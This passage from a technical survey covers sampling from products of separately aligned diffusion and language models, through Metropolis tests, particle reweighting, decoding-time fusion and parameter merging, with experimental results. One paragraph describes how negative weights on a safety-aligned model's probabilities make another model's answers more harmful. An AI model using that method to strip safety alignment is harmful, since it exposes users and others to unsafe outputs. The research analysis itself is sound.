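| Summed guidance, energy | 71.0% | 67.1% | 62.5% | 58.1% | 51.0% |
| HMC with Metropolis test, energy | 91.6% | 82.9% | 80.1% | 76.5% | 72.7% |

For five cubes, HMC with the test beat the better of the two summed-guidance results by 15.3 percentage points. But with one cube (the first column), the formula reduces to an ordinary conditional model, so there is no sum to correct. HMC still raised the energy model's accuracy by 20.6 points, almost as much as the 21.7 points it gained with five cubes. Much of the improvement must therefore have another source, such as coarse denoising steps or errors in the networks. The experiment shows that MCMC draws better samples from these models, but not how much of the gain comes from correcting the composition.

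According to Du and colleagues, the more sophisticated samplers can take five times as long as ordinary diffusion sampling. Energy networks add to this by doubling the computation. Developers also had few energy networks to use, because nearly all published diffusion models output scores.

### A Metropolis test from scores alone

Sjöberg, Lindqvist and colleagues (2026), in *MCMC Correction of Score-Based Diffusion Models for Model Composition*, removed the need for an energy network. A walker who measures the slope all along a path can add up the changes in height, and the same works for log-probabilities:

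log p(x') − log p(x) = ∫ S(x + u · (x' − x), t) · (x' − x) du, with u running from 0 to 1

The sampler evaluates the summed score at a few points on the line between x and x' to approximate the integral. With HMC, it can instead integrate along the path the proposal took and reuse the scores it has already computed there.

On the same two-dimensional task, the score-based test matched the energy-based one. The negative log-likelihood (lower is better) was 8.15 for summed guidance, 5.77 for HMC without a test, 4.07 with the score-based test and 4.09 with the energy-based test. Summed guidance took 0.11 seconds, the score-based version 1.5 seconds and the energy-based version 21 seconds. The score-based version used less than half the memory of the energy-based one.

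Sjöberg and colleagues tested image generation with guidance from a single classifier, at a strength of 20, not with several objectives. They measured image quality by the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when the statistics of generated images are closer to those of real ones. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, HMC with the score-based test reduced the FID from 31.8 to 13.3 and raised the share of images in the requested class from 74.2% to 75.8%. On ImageNet, a larger collection, the FID fell from 14.5 to 11.6, while the share in the requested class went from 50.0% to 49.9%. Each ImageNet image needed up to 19,981 network evaluations instead of 1,000.

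Du and colleagues reported a far larger effect on ImageNet in 2023, where accuracy rose from 18.6% to 94.6%. The two studies used different models and settings, so their figures are not directly comparable. Still, extra moves seem to help accuracy much less when the ordinary sampler already does reasonably well.

The CIFAR-100 sampler accepted only about 5% of its HMC proposals. With two proposals at each of 1,000 noise levels, that is roughly 100 accepted moves per image, and the rest of the extra computation left the image unchanged. Sjöberg and colleagues chose the step sizes that gave the best FID, so smaller steps with more acceptances gave a worse FID. They caution that their acceptance test is not exact, since the network's output is not a true gradient and the integral depends on the path. For CIFAR-100, results from straight and curved paths typically differed by 3.8%.

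Lam, Farghly and colleagues (2026), in *Metropolis-Adjusted Diffusion Models*, use the same integral but build a test that is exact if the score is a true gradient. The score at a random point on the line gives an estimate of the log-ratio that is right on average. Exponentiating that estimate would not give an estimate of the ratio that is right on average, so the method combines a random number of estimates into a simulated coin toss whose chance of heads is proportional to the probability ratio. A second coin turns this into a valid acceptance rule. The procedure can take a lot of computation, and they also offer an approximation that needs only one more score evaluation, at the midpoint of the line.

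With a strong ImageNet model, adding plain Langevin moves made the images worse, raising the FID from 2.32 to 3.64. Adding the moves with the midpoint Metropolis test lowered the FID from 2.32 to 2.15. Using the same computation for more ordinary steps left it at 2.32.

Lam and colleagues tested only single models. The exact method needs a limit on how much the score varies along the line, and the limit they derive holds for data with added Gaussian noise. Compositions would need a different limit, because p_sum,t is generally not the noised version of any data distribution. Aloui, Hasan and colleagues (2025), in *Score-Based Metropolis-Hastings Algorithms*, avoid the integral by training the acceptance probability directly, with a loss that penalizes unequal flow between pairs of points. Their method requires extra training, while the other two work with any existing score model.

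### Weighting many samples at once

Sequential Monte Carlo (SMC) keeps the ordinary denoising step and corrects the population of samples. The sampler starts with K partial samples, called particles, and moves each one using the summed guidance. After every step, it multiplies each particle's weight by a factor that is large where the moves have produced too few samples and small where they have produced too many.

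From time to time, the sampler resamples by drawing K new particles from the current ones, with probabilities proportional to their weights, and then resetting the weights to be equal. With four particles of weight 4, 2, 1 and 1, the first leaves two copies on average, the second leaves one, and the other two leave half a copy each. The copies then separate because each receives its own random noise. As K grows, the population approaches the intended distribution, and particles don't have to stay at a noise level until they settle.

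To do this, the sampler needs the right factor. Skreta, Akhound-Sadegh and colleagues (2025), in *Feynman-Kac Correctors in Diffusion*, derive it by comparing how the target sequence changes as noise is removed with how summed guidance moves the particles. The weights account for any difference. The name comes from the Feynman–Kac formula, which links averages over weighted random paths to differential equations.

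For a sampler that adds noise of variance σ² per unit of time, their conversion rules reduce to two statements about the rate at which a particle's log-weight grows. (Terms that are the same for all particles cancel when the sampler normalises the weights.)

- Raising a model with score s to the power w adds w(w − 1) · (σ²/2) · ‖s‖².
- Multiplying two factors with scores u and v adds σ² · ⟨u, v⟩, where ⟨u, v⟩ is the inner product, the sum of the products of matching entries.

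The anchored product p_1 · p_2 / p_ref has powers 1, 1 and −1. The first rule gives zero for the two aligned models and σ² · ‖s_ref‖² for the reference model. The factor 1/p_ref has the score −s_ref, so the second rule, applied to each of the three pairs, gives σ² · (⟨s_1, s_2⟩ − ⟨s_1, s_ref⟩ − ⟨s_2, s_ref⟩). The total factorises:

σ² · ⟨s_1 − s_ref, s_2 − s_ref⟩ = σ² · ⟨g_1, g_2⟩

A particle's log-weight therefore changes at a rate of σ² times the inner product of the two guidance terms. The particle gains weight when the terms point in similar directions, loses weight when they oppose each other, and keeps the same weight when they are at right angles. In the earlier example, both objectives push poster A towards the same finished image, so copies of A multiply, but they push poster B towards different images, so B tends to disappear from the population.

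Only differences between particles matter. For the linear rewards a·x and b·x, the inner product is a·b / (1 + s)², the same for every particle. The weights stay equal even if the rewards are directly opposed, which fits the earlier finding that summed guidance has no sampling error in this case. For the two quadratic rewards, the inner product is

z² / [(1 + s)² · (1 + 2s)²]

The weight is largest for particles far from zero, which summed guidance had pulled too strongly toward zero. Reweighting the particles raises the final variance from 7/24 to the correct 1/3.

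Soiffer and colleagues prove that the rate is zero everywhere under factorized conditionals, where each objective changes its own group of coordinates, because the guidance terms then have no non-zero entries in common. With more than two objectives at full strength, the rate is the sum of the inner products over all pairs, so safety, helpfulness and style would contribute three inner products.

The rule also applies to classifier-free guidance. At strength γ, the rate is γ(γ − 1) · (σ²/2) · ‖g‖². For γ = 2 this equals σ² · ‖g‖², the inner product for two identical objectives. At γ = 5.5 the rate is more than 12 times as large as at γ = 2, so the weights of different particles can diverge quickly.

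### Images and two-protein molecules

The weights depend only on scores that the sampler already computes, so correcting K particles takes about as much compute as generating K ordinary samples. Skreta and colleagues tested this with the image model SDXL on eight prompts, each for two objects in different colours. They evaluated 16 images per prompt on similarity to the text (CLIP), predicted human preference (ImageReward), and whether detection software found the right objects in the right colours (GenEval).

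| Method | Strength | CLIP | ImageReward | GenEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-free guidance | 7.5 | 36.71 | 0.87 | 0.16 |
| Corrected, exact weights | 5.5 | 36.72 | 0.94 | 0.27 |
| Corrected, clipped weights | 5.5 | 37.85 | 1.13 | 0.28 |

With exact weights, all the images in a batch came out nearly identical, even in large batches, so the researchers ran a separate set of 64 particles for each image. For the clipped variant, they divided the weights by a constant and resampled during only part of the process, which gave about 16 distinct images from 1,024 particles. This variant scored best on all three measures, but because its weights are altered, it no longer targets the stated distribution.

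The comparison favours the corrected methods in two ways. They used a guidance strength of 5.5, which gave the best-looking corrected images, while the baseline used the default of 7.5. A fair test of the correction would include ordinary guidance at 5.5. The corrected methods also selected from 64 particles for each image they kept, whereas the baseline kept every image it generated. The results show that spending more computation this way can improve images, but they are weak evidence on whether a sampler closer to its target distribution produces better ones.

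Skreta and colleagues' second experiment combined two objectives in the sense used here. To find small molecules that bind to two proteins at once, they combined two copies of a molecule generator, each conditioned on one protein. The target was the simple product raised to a power β, with no reference model. For each of 14 protein pairs, they generated 32 molecules in each of five sizes. A docking program then predicted how strongly each molecule binds to each protein, and the table gives the average product of the two scores (higher is better).

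| Power β | Docking, uncorrected | Docking, corrected | Diversity, uncorrected | Diversity, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 64.3 | 64.1 | 0.886 | 0.877 |
| 1 | 69.0 | 69.8 | 0.886 | 0.847 |
| 2 | 68.1 | 75.5 | 0.882 | 0.808 |

At β = 1, where the target is the plain product, the correction made almost no difference. The clear gain came at β = 2, where the target also favours molecules to which the models already assign high probability, but the gain of 7.4 is small compared with the standard deviations, which range from 19 to 33 across the six settings. Diversity fell in every row. All molecules in a batch also had to have the same number of atoms, because inner products add up over coordinates and larger molecules would have received more weight in the sampling just because of their size.

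### The same correction for text

SMC applies in the same way to a language model that generates text from left to right, even though such a model has no scores. The sampler draws tokens from the local product and multiplies each partial answer's weight by the step normaliser z(h).

The inner-product rule computes the same quantity. A short diffusion step of length dt samples from a Gaussian, and each objective shifts its mean by σ² · g_i · dt. Multiplying the two shifted Gaussians and dividing by the reference Gaussian gives a function whose integral, the normaliser of the step, is exp(σ² · ⟨g_1, g_2⟩ · dt). The logarithm of this normaliser is the growth of the log-weight during the step. In both kinds of model, a partial sample gains weight when the objectives raise the probability of the same next moves.

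Discrete diffusion models lie between the two. They start with fully masked text and fill in the positions in any order. *Discrete Feynman-Kac Correctors* (2026) extends the weighting to these models. For a simple product, the sampler adds the two networks' outputs, applies a softmax and draws the missing token. The weight update again corrects for what this step-by-step rule leaves out. When the objective is a reward function, the method compares the current text with versions that have a candidate token in the masked position.

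### When the scores are wrong

Metropolis tests and particle weights both use the scores as if they were exact. Soiffer and colleagues tested the effect of errors in the scores, using two-dimensional Gaussians. One aligned model had variance 10 along the first axis and 1 along the second, and the other had the reverse. They changed the reference model's variance to place the product where training data were either plentiful or scarce. They then compared exact scores with those of a network trained on 10,000 examples. The table gives the distance between the samples and the true product. A single particle corresponds to summed guidance.

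| Region of the product | Do the objectives interact? | Scores | 1 particle | 16 particles | 256 particles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Well covered | Yes | Exact | 0.066 | 0.035 | 0.033 |
| Well covered | Yes | Learned | 0.096 | 0.075 | 0.079 |
| Poorly covered | Yes | Exact | 0.64 | 0.10 | 0.08 |
| Poorly covered | Yes | Learned | 0.85 | 2.01 | 2.83 |
| Poorly covered | No | Exact | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
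| Poorly covered | No | Learned | 0.39 | 1.97 | 2.82 |

Particles worked as expected in theory when the scores were exact, but with learned scores in poorly covered regions they made the result much worse, and adding more particles made it worse still. The cause is clearest in the last row, where the objectives act on separate axes and the correct weights are therefore all equal. The inner products of the learned guidance terms differ from zero there only because the terms are slightly wrong. Resampling then copies the particles whose errors happen to make the objectives appear to agree, and a larger population contains more extreme errors to copy.

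More particles can help in such regions. In a test with mixtures of Gaussians, 16 particles reduced the distance from 3.96 to 2.17, but 256 raised it to 2.67. Soiffer and colleagues saw a similar contrast in their pictures of rooms. When the training pictures often showed a couch and a coffee table together, 16 particles produced the pair, which summed guidance often missed. When the combination was rare, the corrected pictures tended to be more distorted.

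This is a problem for developers, who often combine objectives to get outputs that are rare in the training data. Soiffer and colleagues conjecture that for some such targets, no sampling method can efficiently reach the right distribution with a standard diffusion model. They expect progress to come from changes in training or architecture instead. Their evidence supports the conjecture but does not prove it.

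The weights can also be biased in well-covered regions. Skreta and colleagues' rules assume that the scores at successive noise levels all belong to one noising process. Wen, Grenioux and colleagues (2026) point out in *Error-Corrected Inference-Time Scaling for Imperfect Diffusion Models* that learned scores generally violate this assumption, so the weights remain biased with any number of particles. They instead compute the weights from an energy network, including how its energy changes over time, which does not require the assumption.

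Wen and colleagues can also correct the final distribution if they know the true energy. They tested this on alanine dipeptide, a small molecule often used as a benchmark, by comparing the distribution of its shapes with a reference on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1. The distance was 0.51 when they corrected only the weights and 0.09 when they also used the known energy. Skreta and colleagues' method was numerically unstable on this task. A molecule's energy can be calculated from physics, but there is no formula for the true energy of a helpful answer or a well-drawn poster. For such outputs, a developer could use the improved weights, but the model's own errors would remain.

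### Uneven weights, slow mixing and hard products

Even with perfect scores, high dimensions make the weights uneven. A standard measure of this is the effective number of particles, which is the squared sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For the weights 4, 2, 1 and 1, it is 64/22, or about 2.9 out of four. Suppose each of d pixel values independently adds 0.001 to the variance of the log-weight. If the log-weights follow a Gaussian, the effective share of the particles is exp(−0.001 · d). That is 37% for a thousand values, but one particle in 22,000 for ten thousand, and a 64 by 64 colour image has about 12,300 values. A few particles then supply all the copies, which would explain Skreta and colleagues' near-identical images.

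Frequent resampling keeps the weights even but makes the particles less varied. Wen and colleagues instead adjust the particles' moves so that the weights differ less, and found this essential for stable results. Clipping the weights takes less computation, but the resulting target distribution is unknown.

MCMC doesn't weight its samples, but they may take too long to move between separate regions of high probability. For example, if two clusters are centred on −3 and 3, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, the density halfway between them is about 3 × 10⁻⁸ of its peak, so a sampler that makes small moves will almost never cross. Adding noise of variance 9 merges the clusters into a single hump, which is easy to cross. Annealing therefore distributes the samples while the noise is high. But if the right proportions at low noise differ from those at high noise, samples would have to cross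 after the gap has opened. MCMC also moves more slowly in high dimensions. Lam and colleagues calculate that the best step size for a Gaussian target is inversely proportional to the cube root of the number of dimensions, so with a thousand times as many pixels, the best step is a tenth as large.

Some products are hard to sample however good the models are. One example is a logic puzzle with many true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, each of which mentions three of the variables. The reference model assigns every variable at random, and each aligned model draws evenly from the assignments that satisfy one condition. All of these models are exact and fast. Their anchored product draws evenly from the assignments that satisfy every condition, so a sampler for it would solve the puzzle whenever a solution exists. This is 3-SAT, which no known algorithm solves quickly in every case.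 Practical objectives may be much easier to combine, but having models that are each easy to sample doesn't guarantee that a general-purpose corrector will reach their product quickly.

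## Experiments that fuse separately aligned models

Suppose a developer has one model aligned to safety and another aligned to helpfulness, both trained from the same reference model. To combine the objectives, the developer can train a new model on a weighted sum of the rewards, average the parameters of the two existing models, or run both and combine their predictions. If training were perfect, the new model would have the same product distribution as an exact combination of the two models' predictions. Most experiments compare these options by scoring the outputs with reward models. But an output can score well without coming from the product distribution, so the scores are weak evidence about sampling error.

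### From the best whole answer to a greedy token rule

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, introduced an early method of this kind for language models, called multi-objective decoding. It uses one aligned model per objective and weights that add up to one, so the product is the weighted geometric mean of the aligned models. They derive a rule for choosing tokens in three steps:

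1. Start from the product distribution, whose normaliser is a sum over every possible answer.
2. To avoid the normaliser, look for a single answer instead of a distribution. Among all answers whose weighted reward reaches some threshold C, take the one with the highest probability under the reference model. The answer that maximises p_ref(x) · exp(Σ w_i · r_i(x) / β) solves this problem for some C.
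3. Build the answer greedily. At each position, take the token with the highest value of Σ w_i · log p_i(token | text so far).

To prove step 2, let x' be the answer with the highest score, and set C to its weighted reward. If another answer had at least this reward and a higher reference probability, it would also have a higher score, which contradicts the choice of x'. The calculation determines the threshold C, so a developer cannot use the rule to request a particular level of reward.

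Step 3 is an approximation. In the earlier example with four answers to the bathtub question, weights of one half give each baking-soda answer 29% of the product distribution and each bleach answer 21%, so Step 2 would choose a baking-soda answer. But the greedy rule starts with "Bleach", because both aligned models give that word a probability of 56%. That leaves only the two bleach answers, each of which scores poorly on one of the objectives.

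Greedy decoding also returns the same answer to a given prompt every time. Shi and colleagues state that their method "does not yield a sampling policy", so they could not measure its KL divergence from the reference model, a common check for whether a model gets high reward by drifting into unnatural text. They printed example answers instead. High rewards in their experiments do not show that the method sampled from the product distribution.

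Their guarantee for imperfect aligned models also applies to the whole-answer product, not the greedy rule. Suppose each model's log-probability for any answer is within L of the ideal value, and the KL divergence from the reference model to each aligned model, actual or ideal, is at most D. Then the KL divergence from the resulting product to the ideal one is at most 2 · exp(D) · L. This bound is already about 300 times L when D is 5, and D tends to grow with answer length.

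### Merging parameters and retraining

The baseline that takes the least compute is rewarded soups, which averages the parameters of the aligned models using the same weights w_i, θ = Σ w_i · θ_i, so the developer runs only one model. All the models must have the same architecture and starting point, whereas multi-objective decoding requires only that they share a tokenizer.

Merging relies on the assumption that the best model for any weighted reward is among the averages of the separately aligned models. Shi and colleagues show that this is not always true, using a two-layer network as a counterexample. The network has three outputs, which are equally likely under the reference model, and each of three rewards gives one point to a different output. Each aligned model has a single 1 in each layer, in a position that depends on its reward. Averaging the models with coefficients λ_i multiplies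 each model's 1s by its coefficient in both layers, so the merged network's logits are λ_1², λ_2² and λ_3².

For reward weights of 0, 1/3 and 2/3 and β = 1, the optimal logits are 0, 1/3 and 2/3, plus any constant t. The merged network can match them only if its coefficients are √t, √(t + 1/3) and √(t + 2/3). These add up to at least 1.39, but the coefficients of an average must add up to one. With the reward weights as coefficients, the merged model gives the three outputs probabilities of 27%, 30% and 42%, while the optimal probabilities are 23%, 32% and 45%. Averaging the models' logits gives the optimal probabilities.

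Different parameters can compute the same function. An attention layer multiplies its query and key matrices, so reversing the signs of both leaves the output unchanged. But averaging the reversed matrices with the originals partly cancels them. Shi and colleagues tested this with two T5 models, one aligned to relevance and the other to factuality. Merging the models' parameters performed about as well as combining their predictions, but fell noticeably behind when they reversed these signs in the last two layers of one model. Ordinary training is unlikely to reverse signs in this way, so the test shows that merging can fail but doesn't measure how often it does.

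Retraining is the baseline that takes more compute. MORLHF uses reinforcement learning on the weighted sum of rewards, while MODPO learns from pairs of answers with a preference label. Both need a separate training run for each set of weights, and one reinforcement learning run in these experiments took 18 hours on three workers. Perfect retraining would give the product distribution, so any difference between the retrained and fused models comes from imperfect training or from decoding.

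### Summaries, assistants and safety

In their first experiment, Shi and colleagues aligned Llama 2 7B models to summary quality and faithfulness, using a public collection of Reddit posts. They scored the summaries at eleven weightings of the two objectives, using the reward models from training. Fused models generally achieved better combinations of the two rewards than merged or retrained ones.

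The second experiment used conversations from Anthropic's public preference dataset, with separate models for helpfulness, harmlessness and humour. Fusion beat merging on every pair of objectives, but retraining on the combined reward did best on the pair of harmlessness and humour.

With all three objectives, fusion beat merging at seven of ten weightings. The table shows the weighted reward for six of them.

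| Weights: helpful, harmless, humorous | Fused | Merged |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.8 | 1.28 | 1.18 |
| 0.1, 0.8, 0.1 | 1.14 | 1.06 |
| 1/3 each | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| 0.6, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.61 | 0.70 |
| 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 1.19 | 1.27 |

The 12.8% improvement over merging reported in the abstract comes from the row with equal weights, where the difference is 0.05 points. In that row, the fused model scored higher than the merged model on harmlessness (0.50 against 0.22) and humor, but lower on helpfulness (0.15 against 0.49). Merging scored higher overall at three of the four weightings that put at least 0.4 on helpfulness. As with the summaries, the same reward models were used to train the components and grade the answers, so the scores cannot show whether the models exploited flaws in those rewards.

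For safety alignment, Shi and colleagues trained versions of Alpaca 7B on two sets of preference labels, one for better answers and one for safer answers. Separate reward models scored their responses to 200 prompts. Fusion generally beat merging, but MODPO did slightly better than fusion.

The experiments also included negative weights. Raising the weight of the helpful model from 1 to 5 while lowering that of the safe model from 0 to −4 reduced the harmlessness score from −8.3 to −14.9. The helpfulness score rose from 7.3 to 8.7 and then fell to 7.5. Merging with strongly negative weights produced a single repeated word. Someone with access to a safety-aligned model's probabilities can therefore use them to make another model's answers more harmful, without training an unsafe model.

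The last experiment combined three models from the open Tülu 2 family: a 7B model trained for coding, a 13B model aligned for safety, and a 13B model aligned for general answer quality. It measured performance with standard tests instead of rewards.

| Model or weights (coding, safety, quality) | Coding | Mathematics | Reasoning | Toxic outputs (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding model | 41.7 | 33.0 | 49.1 | 5.0 |
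| Safety model | 26.2 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 0.0 |
| Quality model | 27.4 | 49.5 | 49.4 | 1.1 |
| 0.33, 0.33, 0.34 | 22.0 | 48.5 | 55.7 | 0.01 |
| 0.57, 0.10, 0.33 | 35.4 | 49.0 | 55.0 | 0.63 |
| 0.75, 0.10, 0.15 | 45.1 | 44.0 | 53.0 | 0.58 |

The combination beat the coding model on all four tests when that model had most of the weight, although both other models were better at mathematics. It was worse at coding than any of its components when the weights were nearly equal. The results show that fusion can be useful, but they do not test the theory, because the derivation requires all components to come from one reference model. These components could not have, since they were of two different sizes.

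### Fusing the steps of a diffusion model

At each denoising step, a diffusion model draws a slightly cleaner image from a Gaussian distribution. Zhang, Wang and Zou (2026), in *Step-level Denoising-time Diffusion Alignment with Multiple Objectives*, combine aligned models by multiplying these Gaussians, each raised to its weight. If model i has mean μ_i and variance σ_i² at the current step, the exponent of the product is −Σ w_i · ‖z − μ_i‖² / (2σ_i²), where z is the next image. This is again quadratic in z, so the product is a Gaussian with

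1/σ² = Σ w_i / σ_i²

μ = σ² · Σ (w_i / σ_i²) · μ_i

μ is a precision-weighted mean, where precision is the inverse of variance. For example, in one dimension, equal weights on N(0, 1) and N(10, 4) give a mean of 2 and a variance of 1.6, whereas the plain average of the means is 5. If all the models have the same variance, μ is the plain weighted average of their means, and the method is summed guidance with weights that add up to one.

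Zhang and colleagues prove that this rule has no approximation error for a particular training goal, which they define separately for each step:

maximise E_π[A(x_t, z)] − λ · KL(π(· | x_t) ‖ p_ref(· | x_t))

The number λ has the same role as β. To define the advantage A, let Q(z) be the average reward of the finished image if the sampler moves to z and the reference model takes all remaining steps. A is Q(z) minus the average of Q over the reference model's own choices of z. The best policy for objective i is

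π_i(z | x_t) ∝ p_ref(z | x_t) · exp(Q_i(z) / λ)

Q is an ordinary average under a fixed model, so the Q of a weighted sum of rewards is the same weighted sum of their separate Qs. Exponentiating that sum gives a product, so the best policy for the combined reward is exactly the weighted product of the π_i at every step.

However, this policy generally does not produce the product distribution over finished images. That distribution requires the average of the exponentiated reward, E[exp(r(x) / λ) | z], whereas the step-level goal exponentiates the average reward (see the section on diffusion models). Suppose one candidate z always leads to a reward of 1, and another leads to 0 or 2 with equal probability. Both have an average reward of 1, so the step-level policy favours neither. With λ = 1, the average of exp(r) is 2.7 for the first and 4.2 for the second. With λ = 0.1, the value in Zhang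 and colleagues' experiments, the second candidate's weight should be scaled up about 11,000 times as much as the first's.

This error occurs even with a single objective. In the earlier Gaussian example, tilting N(0, 1) by the reward −x²/2 gives a variance of 1/2. A stochastic sampler that follows the step-level policy in very small steps ends with a variance of (1 − e⁻²)/2, or 0.43. Fusing two such models with equal weights adds no further error, so the variance stays at 0.43 instead of 0.5.

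Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the product over finished images is hard to compute. They criticise two earlier methods because their step-by-step rules were obtained by ignoring terms or by applying the product to each step without justification. Their own sampler is identical to the one in DeRaDiff, one of these two methods. They add a goal for which this sampler is exact, but do not supply the terms that the product over finished images would require.

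### Tests on coloured objects

Zhang and colleagues aligned one copy of Stable Diffusion v1.5 to ImageReward, which scores how well an image matches its prompt, and another to VILA, which scores visual appeal. They generated 32 images for each of 25 prompts about coloured objects, such as a blue apple. Each cell in the table gives the average ImageReward score followed by the average VILA score.

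| Method | ImageReward weight 0.2 | Weight 0.5 | Weight 0.8 | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.22, −0.15 | 0.22, −0.15 | 0.22, −0.15 | 5 |
| Step-level fusion | 0.40, 0.52 | 0.61, 0.26 | 0.65, 0.02 | 10 |
| Merged parameters | 0.24, 0.37 | 0.38, 0.04 | 0.65, −0.12 | 5 |
| Search using rewards (CoDe) | 0.40, 0.05 | 0.60, 0.01 | 0.66, −0.07 | 185 |
| Reward gradients (RGG) | 0.21, 0.42 | 0.23, 0.23 | 0.27, 0.00 | 122 |

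Fusion matched or beat the other methods on both scores at every weighting, except for one result that was 0.01 worse. It took twice as long as running one model but far less time than the two methods that evaluate rewards during sampling. The figures for those two methods come from an earlier paper. Zhang and colleagues did not compare fusion with a model retrained on the combined reward, include human ratings, or measure the distance from any intended distribution.

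The experiment also does not meet the conditions of the theorem. It used models trained with DPOK, a reinforcement learning method that computes rewards and penalties under the model being trained, not under the reference model. Perfect training with this method would come close to tilting the distribution of finished images. Fusing the resulting models step by step would then produce the same sampling error as summing guidance.

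Precision weighting also changes the balance between the objectives. The VILA model used a noise setting of 1.0, and the ImageReward model used 0.8. The standard deviation at each step is proportional to this setting, so the ImageReward model has about 1.56 times the precision of the VILA model and contributes about 61% of the fused mean at nominally equal weights. Zhang and colleagues left out the existing method that assumes equal variances because it does not apply to these two models, so it is unclear how much the precision weighting contributed to the higher scores.

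### Token-level reward models and changing weights

Later work on language models has tried to avoid running one large model per objective. One approach, GenARM, keeps the base model unchanged and trains a smaller reward model for each objective to score every possible next token. The sampler adds the weighted scores to the base model's log-probabilities. Lin, Jiang and colleagues (2025) argue in *PARM* that these reward models can conflict when combined because each was trained separately.

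GenARM needs one reward model per objective. An alternative is to use a single reward model that takes the objective weights as an input. Its parameters include a low-rank update, B · W · A, where the small matrix W depends on the objective weights and the larger matrices B and A do not. The sampler then runs one base model and one reward model for any number of objectives. A 7B reward model can guide a 65B base model.

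Lin and colleagues report that, on tasks involving safety and helpfulness, their method's answers matched the requested weights better than those of earlier methods. *UniARM* (2026), a successor, separates shared and objective-specific features differently and reports better alignment with no more trainable parameters or inference time. Neither result shows whether the earlier mismatch came from sampling error, poorly scaled rewards or a real trade-off. Using a single reward model removes the sum over objectives, but the sampler still multiplies the probabilities of two models and normalises at every token, so the gap between local and global products remains.

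Developers may also not know which weights to use. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Multi-Objective Controlled Decoding of Large Language Models*, calculate them during generation, with the aim of raising the reward that is doing worst:

max over π, min over w: λ · Σ w_i · V_i(π) − KL(π ‖ p_ref)

V_i is the average final reward for objective i if the sampler chooses the next block of tokens from π and the reference model generates the rest. The sampler draws several candidate blocks from the reference model and estimates each V_i for every block. It starts with equal weights, shifts them towards the objectives that are scoring poorly, and keeps the block with the highest weighted value.

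Son and colleagues report that, with up to ten objectives, their method achieves higher worst-case rewards and win rates than the baselines, as scored by reward models and language-model judges. These results do not measure how well the method samples from a product distribution. Its weights change from block to block, and it keeps the best candidate instead of sampling one. Like the step-level diffusion method, it uses average rewards, whereas the whole-answer product requires averages of exponentiated rewards.

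### Comparing fused and retrained models

*PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) made the strongest comparison of fusion with retraining. The researchers trained a separate model on each combined reward and measured how closely fusion reproduced that model's reward and next-token probabilities. Most of their models were versions of Qwen3-0.6B, a small open language model. They aligned one group of experts to 20 simple properties that a program can check, such as readability and formality, and other groups to learned reward models, including a pair for helpfulness and harmlessness.

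The reward error in the table is zero if the fused model gains as much reward over the reference model as the retrained model does, and one if its reward is as far from the retrained model's as the reference model's is. The baseline is either the highest-scoring of several reference answers or the single best expert, whichever does better. The relative distance is the fused model's average KL divergence per token from the retrained model, divided by the reference model's. All figures are medians over the combined rewards.

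| Experts and training method | Combined rewards | Error, fused | Error, baseline | Error, second training run | Relative distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Program-checked rewards, GRPO | 32 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.12 | 0.24 |
| Program-checked rewards, DPO | 32 | 0.21 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 1.05 |
| Four general reward models, PPO | 8 | 0.08 | 0.13 | not reported | 0.29 |
| Helpfulness and harmlessness, PPO | 3 | 0.22 | 0.07 | not reported | 0.58 |

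GRPO and PPO train a model on answers it generates during training, while DPO uses a fixed set of answers. Fusing the DPO experts recovered most of the reward, but the typical fused model was slightly farther from the retrained model than the reference model was, and only 13 of the 32 fused models were closer. With GRPO and PPO experts, all 43 fused models were closer. Similar rewards therefore do not imply similar distributions, and the training method affects how well fusion works.

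For helpfulness and harmlessness, the fused models used the same weights as the combined rewards and did worse than the baseline. When Hamidieh and colleagues estimated the weights from sample answers instead, the error fell to 0.07, the same as the baseline's. These differences are uncertain because there were only three combined rewards.

The program-checked rewards also required stronger guidance. GRPO and DPO discard the scale of the reward in this setup, so a model retrained on an average of many rewards moves about as far from the reference model as a single expert does. The experts' log-probability differences partly cancel when averaged, which leaves the fused model too close to the reference. The extra strength was calculated from the experts, without using the retrained model. With this stronger guidance, the fused model no longer targets the original weighted product.

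Fusion also reproduced specific trade-offs. In a mathematics test with rewards for correctness and answer length, the fused models came within 1.3 percentage points of the retrained models' accuracy and within 15 tokens of their average length. The best single expert differed from the retrained models by up to 10 points or 88 tokens.

Hamidieh and colleagues also apply the method to new rewards for which no weights are known. They score a small set of sample answers with the new reward, use linear regression to predict those scores from the experts' log-probability differences, and take the regression coefficients as the weights. The regression's accuracy on held-out answers indicates whether the existing experts cover the new reward. In tests on 50 such rewards, the method failed on 3 of the 23 with good coverage and 15 of the other 27. A test counted as a failure if the combined model recovered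 less than half of the reward gain and was no closer to the retrained model than the reference model was.

This comparison still does not measure the distance from the product distribution. The retrained models only approximate that distribution, and Hamidieh and colleagues measured the divergence along each retrained model's greedy answers, not along random samples. They describe their token-by-token rule as an approximation to the whole-answer product. For diffusion models, they derive the correction term that a weighted average of denoisers leaves out, but drop it in practice. Their image results are qualitative, and they fitted the weights to the target model's noise predictions, so the images do not show that the method can predict the effect of a new reward.

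### Measuring the distance from the product

Kurennoy and colleagues measured sampling error more directly, using the step normalisers that a local sampler already computes. The earlier identity p_global = q · ρ / Z, in which q is the local product and ρ the product of its step normalisers, gives

KL(q ‖ p_global) = log Z − E_q[log ρ(x)]

Z is the average of ρ under q. The logarithm of a sample average of ρ is, on average, at most log Z. A developer can therefore generate several answers to a prompt and subtract the average of log ρ from the log of the average ρ. Averaging this difference over many prompts gives a lower bound on the sampling error without computing Z.

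With 17 answers per prompt and equal weights, this method gave the bounds already mentioned, 1.6 for accuracy and brevity in mathematics and 0.28 for helpfulness and harmlessness. The bounds were lower at unequal weights. For accuracy and brevity, the bound was 0.74 with a weight of 0.25 on accuracy and 1.33 with a weight of 0.75. For helpfulness and harmlessness, it was 0.06 with a weight of 0.25 on helpfulness and 0.16 with a weight of 0.75.

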